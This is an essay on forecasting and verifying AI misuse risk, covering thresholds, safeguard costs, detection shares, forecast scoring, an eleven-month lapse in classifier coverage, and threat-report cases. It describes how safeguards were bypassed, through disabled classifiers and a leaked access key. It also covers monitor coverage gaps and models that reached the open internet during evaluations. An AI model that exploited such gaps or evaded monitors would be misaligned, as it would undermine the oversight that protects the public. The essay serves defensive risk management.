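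Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that a model's ability alone doesn't determine whether criminals will use it or how much harm they will do with it. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count fell sharply that year when a provider of free web domains shut down. Writing emails probably wasn't what limited the criminals, so saving them time on it added little harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. The evidence also predates today's much more capable models.

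The worm report tries to avoid this mistake by first identifying what limits attackers. It concludes that the main obstacle is finding exploits that spread without victims doing anything and work against widely used software. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, GovAI estimates that worms would cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. In a small survey, respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed this capability was widely available. They disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

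*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of estimate to the form of release. It multiplies the harm expected from an openly available service by an exposure factor, which is 1 for that service, lower if only vetted customers have access, and potentially higher if anyone can download the model. Under the paper's central assumptions, a model that can carry out a complete network intrusion would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if exposure fell to about 1.5% of the public level, which implies that an ordinary public release would add about $67 billion a year. The authors chose the inputs themselves for illustration, so the 1.5% is a target for an auditor to test, and there is no evidence yet that vetting customers can reduce exposure that far.

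### Numerical limits and verbal judgements

Supporters of numerical thresholds argue that without a measure of risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers also lets experts find exactly where they disagree, even when the numbers are poor. They point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment for similar reasons. Anterola and colleagues add that when developers' thresholds can't be compared, a company can weaken its own while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which pressures the others to do the same.

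Some developers already set numerical thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the AI company Magic's cyber threshold is a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. But a threshold of 100 deaths specifies only how severe an event must be. Unless the developer also states what probability it will accept, readers can't tell whether it would tolerate a yearly chance of one in ten or only one in a million.

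In February 2026 Anthropic expressed its conclusions in words, judging the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones to be low "but with substantial uncertainty". It describes the threat from new weapons as "inherently uncertain", and a precise probability could suggest knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic considers its models' abilities together with its safeguards, and explains the reasoning behind each verdict at length. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

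Others give more specific reasons for caution about numbers. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' view that biological data are uncertain, that conditions vary from place to place, and that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to write down. These problems make uplift hard to quantify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an ability that seems advanced today may become routine for defenders, so a fixed cyber threshold can go out of date.

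Both sides have a point, but the verbal approach has a serious weakness as a basis for release. "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 to one reader and one in a million to another, and a developer could accept a hundredfold increase in risk while still calling it "very low". A numerical estimate may be just as uncertain, but its range shows the uncertainty. Righetti recommends using both, with numbers to expose disagreements and qualitative analysis to draw on security specialists' knowledge. Even Anterola and colleagues, who want common numerical limits, found the biological evidence too limited to set one, and say their harm model should inform release decisions without determining them.

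They also propose a threshold that needs no estimate of harm. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. In tests reported in April 2026, GPT-5.5 did this in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview later did it in six of ten. The threshold is easy to check, but both models have already crossed it, so developers can't use it to decide how strict the safeguards for their successors should be.

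A single number can be misleading too. A service that causes $10 million of harm every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion, but a regulator might reasonably treat them differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a risk assessment needn't reduce risk to one value, and that researchers don't yet know how best to combine related scenarios. Instead of a single number, a developer could publish a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that yearly harm will exceed each of a range of amounts.

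For any limit, the developer has to specify what it is comparing its model with. The uplift model compares a world with the AI model to a world without it. Anthropic reports both a marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and an absolute risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Suppose that two companies offer equally capable unguarded models, and that yearly harm would rise from 0.05D to 0.30D whether one or both were available. Withdrawing only one would not reduce the harm, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. A limit on marginal risk alone would therefore let both companies continue, even though their models together add 0.25D to yearly harm.

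### The cost to ordinary users

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests, and a release decision should account for this. The invented service handles 10 billion requests a month, nearly all of them benign. If its classifiers wrongly block one in 1,000, they block about 120 million a year. Suppose each wrongful block wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time on average, and a stricter version would block twice as many harmless requests but return attackers' chances of success to what they were without the model.

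| | Yearly harm from attacks | Yearly cost to benign users |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.30D | $0 |
| Current safeguards | 0.10D | $120 million |
| Stricter safeguards | 0.05D | $240 million |

The current safeguards are worth their cost if D is more than $600 million, and the stricter ones are worth the additional cost if D is more than $2.4 billion. The stricter safeguards are harder to justify because their additional cost is the same as the cost of the current ones, but they prevent only a quarter as much additional harm. In this example, refusing to release the model would prevent no more harm than the stricter safeguards would, and users would lose all of the model's benefits.

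Righetti's middle estimate for an engineered epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, or about $22 trillion at the report's value per life. The stricter safeguards would be worthwhile even if that figure were a thousand times too high. If a successful attack cost $10 million, even the current safeguards would be worthwhile only if attackers made about 600 attempts a year instead of ten. A developer therefore has good reason to accept many more false positives in biology than in most other subjects.

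A dollar per blocked request is too low an estimate of the harm for some users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the ability to find software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. If a classifier stops a security engineer from finding a flaw that a criminal later uses, the classifier has caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Exempting vetted professionals reduces this harm, but the developer then has to include stolen or misused exemptions in its forecast.

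Wrongly blocking a user and missing an attack also harm different people. Blocked users are customers, and they complain immediately. The victims of a rare attack may never have used the service, and nobody knows who they will be before it happens. A developer that relies on complaints to set its classifiers will probably make them too lenient.

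## Checking the forecast after release

Once the model is in use, the developer can compare its forecast with what happens. But the developer can count only the incidents it detects, so the count depends on the quality of its detectors as well as on the number of incidents.

### Recording the forecast

Before each period begins, the developer should write down its prediction in a form that could turn out to be wrong. With the figures from the earlier simulation, the entry for January might look like this:

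| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Written | 28 December |
| Period | 1 to 31 January, counted on 30 April |
| Incident | An account gets at least one useful harmful answer |
| Actual incidents | Median 89, 90% range 17 to 1,000 |
| Share detected by 30 April | 50%, from tests with hired attackers |
| Detected incidents | Median 45, 90% range about 8 to 500 |
| Chance of a shared jailbreak | 10% |
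| Replaced early if | A safeguard, product or model changes |

The three-month wait gives late reports time to arrive. The developer's records include only detected incidents, so it needs to estimate the share detected to compare them with the forecast. It needs to make this estimate before it sees the count, because afterwards it could choose a share that makes almost any count fit.

### Detected incidents and actual incidents

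A better detector can make a falling number of incidents look like a rising one. Suppose the developer installs one in the spring.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 30% | 70% |
| Detected incidents | 30 | 42 |

Detected incidents rose by 40% while actual incidents fell by 40%. Dividing each count by the share of incidents detected gives the right totals if the developer knows those shares. A safer way to find the trend is to keep the old detector running alongside the new one. It would find 18 incidents in June, down from 30, which matches the actual fall of 40%. This works until attackers learn to avoid the old detector.

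Anthropic has made changes of this kind. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after responding. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed, so a rise in detected misuse after June could come from the detector alone. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for misuse that both miss.

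A change to a classifier can also lower the number of flags. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier so that it triggers on far fewer benign biology requests. The count would have fallen even if attackers had changed nothing.

If detection has several stages, the share detected is the product of the shares that pass each one. A monitor might read 25% of traffic and flag 80% of the incidents it reads, and a filter might keep 40% of those flags. Reviewers would then see 8% of incidents. A month with no detections would still be compatible with about 37 incidents, by the rule of three.

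Real shares can be lower. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor of Anthropic's internal AI use checks 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which a model uses tools. A second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. The system is meant to detect misbehaving models, but one meant to detect misuse by users would miss incidents in the same way.

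Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so the share detected depends on how long the developer keeps its records. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking at requests over time, and it is moving to 30-day retention for its most capable models. A developer with 30 days of records can't run a new detector over last year's traffic to correct the old counts. Under agreements with some other customers, Anthropic keeps no conversation data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic has released a tool for these customers that checks for misuse while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. A forecaster should estimate the share detected separately for each of these groups.

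Counts from different searches may not use the same unit. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents involving its own models' behaviour. Rep. Casar's office then asked which period and models the runs covered, and whether there were any other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. One evaluation can contain several incidents, so the change from three incidents to four evaluations may not be an increase.

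### Scoring the forecast

The simplest check is to count how often the outcome falls within the forecast range. A developer that makes twelve monthly forecasts with well-calibrated 90% ranges should expect about one miss. It would have three or more misses 11% of the time and four or more only 3% of the time, so four misses are good evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Few misses are weaker evidence that the ranges are wide enough, because a developer whose ranges contained the outcome only 70% of the time would still have a 25% chance of missing no more than twice.

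These percentages are correct only if the months are independent. But if the estimated adversarial share was too low in January, it will probably be too low in June as well, so twelve misses may come from one mistake. Forecasts for different products and kinds of misuse give a better test than a long series for one service.

A forecaster could pass the coverage check by making every range enormous. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% range it is

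score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

and lower scores are better. The earlier simulation gave a range of 65 to 95 with fixed inputs and 16 to 310 with uncertain ones. If 80 incidents occur, the narrow range scores 30 and the wide one 294. If 150 occur, the narrow range scores 1,130 and the wide one still scores 294. When counts can run from 17 to 1,000, the developer should apply the formula to their logarithms, or one jailbreak month will decide the score for the whole year.

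The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), suits rare events better than the Brier score, a common choice for probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a shared jailbreak appears after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it a chance of one in a million. The second forecast was far worse, but the Brier scores hardly differ, at 0.98 and almost exactly 1. The logarithmic scores differ clearly, at 4.6 and 13.8.

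The forecast total can also be right by accident. Suppose the forecast assumed 10,000 adversarial accounts with a 0.4% chance of success each, when there were actually 1,000 with a 4% chance. Both give 40 incidents, so an ordinary month would not reveal the error. If a jailbreak then let half of the adversarial accounts succeed, the forecast would be 5,000 incidents and the outcome 500. The developer should therefore separately score its predictions of the adversarial share, the success rate in the next red-team test, and the time to fix a jailbreak.

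### Updating the inputs

If there are three times as many incidents as forecast, you can't tell from the count alone whether there were more attackers or more successes per attacker. A new audit can check the number of attackers, and a new round of red-teaming can check how often each one succeeds.

The developer can combine a new audit with its old estimate by taking a weighted average of their logarithms, with each weight equal to one divided by the variance of that logarithm. The simulation used 2,000 adversarial accounts, with a 90% range of 800 to 5,000. If an audit finds about 1,200, with a range of 800 to 1,800, the combined estimate is about 1,300, with a range of 900 to 1,900. The audit gets most of the weight because its range is narrower. But that range has to allow for adversarial accounts that no detector flagged. Earlier reviews of 3,000 unflagged accounts could not rule out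 nearly 100,000 such adversarial accounts. An audit that covered only flagged accounts should update only the estimate for flagged accounts.

Averaging makes sense only if both estimates describe the same thing. Suppose the first red-team test produced about 20 real successes in 20,000 attempts and a repeat produces 40. Chance alone would rarely cause a difference this large, so something has probably changed, such as the attackers' methods. Pooling the tests would give a success rate of 0.15%, but the current rate is probably closer to 0.2%. The developer should drop the old test or give it much less weight.

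### Eleven months without a classifier

Safeguards were not running on part of Anthropic's service, and the company's August 2026 Risk Report corrected an earlier assessment that had overlooked this. Every forecast so far has assumed that the safeguards were running.

The gap described earlier affected about 50,000 contractors on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. It began in May 2025, when the company introduced its blocking classifiers for biology, and ended in April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the classifiers and their logging for these contractors. According to The Next Web, the contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but for many of them the vetting was too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries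 about.

Claude Sonnet 5, which screened the contractors' messages afterwards, marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 in full and also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

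The search is good evidence about the 62 but weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got hired at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. The 30 transcripts checked out of 378 were clean, but roughly a tenth of the 378 could still be something worse.

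The red-teaming exercises could also show how much the search missed. They are known attempts to get harmful answers, so the fraction of them that Sonnet 5 marked would estimate its sensitivity.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the feedback platforms. It has since raised its rating of the February risk to low. Neither rating is a number, so nobody can calculate how large the error was.

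Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi agrees with this worry, and would guess that someone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers might well have gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. A second case, from April 2026, supports that view. After an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors had obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These models included Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the forecast should account for the full two weeks of access.

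A forecast can include missing safeguards with one more input. Let g be the fraction of adversarial accounts that reach the model without them. Then

fraction that succeed = (1 − g) × success rate with safeguards + g × success rate without them

Suppose 80% of adversarial accounts would succeed without safeguards and g is 1%. For 1,000 adversarial accounts, the expected incidents are:

| Success rate with safeguards | If safeguards always run | If 1% of accounts avoid them |
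|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 48 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 12 |
| 0.04% | 0.4 | 8 |

Making the safeguards 100 times better cuts incidents only by a factor of about six, because almost all the remaining incidents come from accounts that avoid the safeguards. A developer's forecast therefore depends more on g as its classifiers improve.

Nobody has enough data to estimate g well, but zero is clearly wrong. At least one group of people could use Anthropic's models without the classifiers for about eleven of the fourteen months from May 2025 to mid-July 2026, when the report's coverage ended. Using the company's share of traffic without classifiers as g would underestimate it if attackers looked for such gaps, and overestimate it if contractors were less likely than the public to be attackers. The Next Web notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell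 whether Anthropic's record is typical.

A simple alarm that goes off when a route to the model produces no flags for too long could shorten future gaps. Even if the classifiers wrongly flagged only one exchange in a million, the feedback platforms' roughly 400,000 exchanges a day should have produced a flag every two or three days, so two weeks without any would have been very unlikely. The developer can also test every route with requests that its classifiers should always block. Both checks require a complete list of routes, and Anthropic's February assessment had left out the feedback platforms.

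### What the September 2026 threat report adds

Case studies can reveal details that incident counts omit, and several in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report would change the inputs to a forecast. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When the malware had been detected, the agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. A harm estimate would therefore be too low for this group if it assumed that defenders will stop an attack once they recognise the malware.

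In one operation, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. They reached these organisations through a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. A forecast that counted this as one successful account would have needed a large multiplier to estimate the number of victims, and a plan to respond within a month would have been far too slow.

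In another case, an attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen AI access key. The requests came from an account whose owner had done nothing wrong. Identity checks at sign-up wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse, and the adversarial share leaves it out if it counts only accounts opened by attackers.

New methods can also fit poorly into the categories analysts use for counting. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic classified all 13,873 observations of malicious activity using an existing catalogue of techniques. But the catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, so counts of techniques could stay flat while that behaviour spread.

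A forecaster can't calculate the rate of misuse from these cases alone, just as they can't from a count of bans. They would also need the number of active accounts and the share of misuse that investigators find.

Without these numbers, even a striking result is hard to interpret. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable was publicly available for only the last part of the period. Suppose investigators found 20 cases and Fable had handled a tenth of the relevant traffic. If Fable were no safer than the other models, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 cases involved it.

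### When to make a new forecast

The developer should decide in advance which events should lead to a new forecast before the old one expires, and what action each event triggers.

| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak becomes public | Test it the same day, run the jailbreak scenario with newcomers included, and restrict access if the result exceeds the limit |
| The flag rate changes but the detector has not | Audit the highest-scoring accounts before changing ε |
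| A busy route to the model produces no flags | Treat the safeguard as absent until a test shows otherwise, then search the stored records |
| The developer changes a detector | Run the old and new versions together and re-estimate the share detected |
| A new product opens | Confirm that every safeguard runs on it, and give it its own ε and success rate |
| A more capable model is ready | Repeat the red-teaming and uplift tests, and widen the range for ε |
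| A competitor tightens its safeguards | Add a scenario in which its attackers arrive |
| Two outcomes in a row fall outside the range | Check each input separately |

The total flag rate is a poor way to detect a rise in the adversarial share. Because most flags in the invented service are false positives, doubling the number of adversarial accounts would raise the total by less than 1%, and a new school term could cause a larger change. The rise would be much clearer among the highest-scoring accounts, where reviewers who had found 140 adversarial accounts in a sample of 2,000 would find about 260 after the doubling.

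It has become harder to tell when a model is more capable, because some tests no longer register improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this made it less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model. A developer that waits for test scores to rise before updating its forecast could miss a gain in capability, so it should make a new forecast for every new model.
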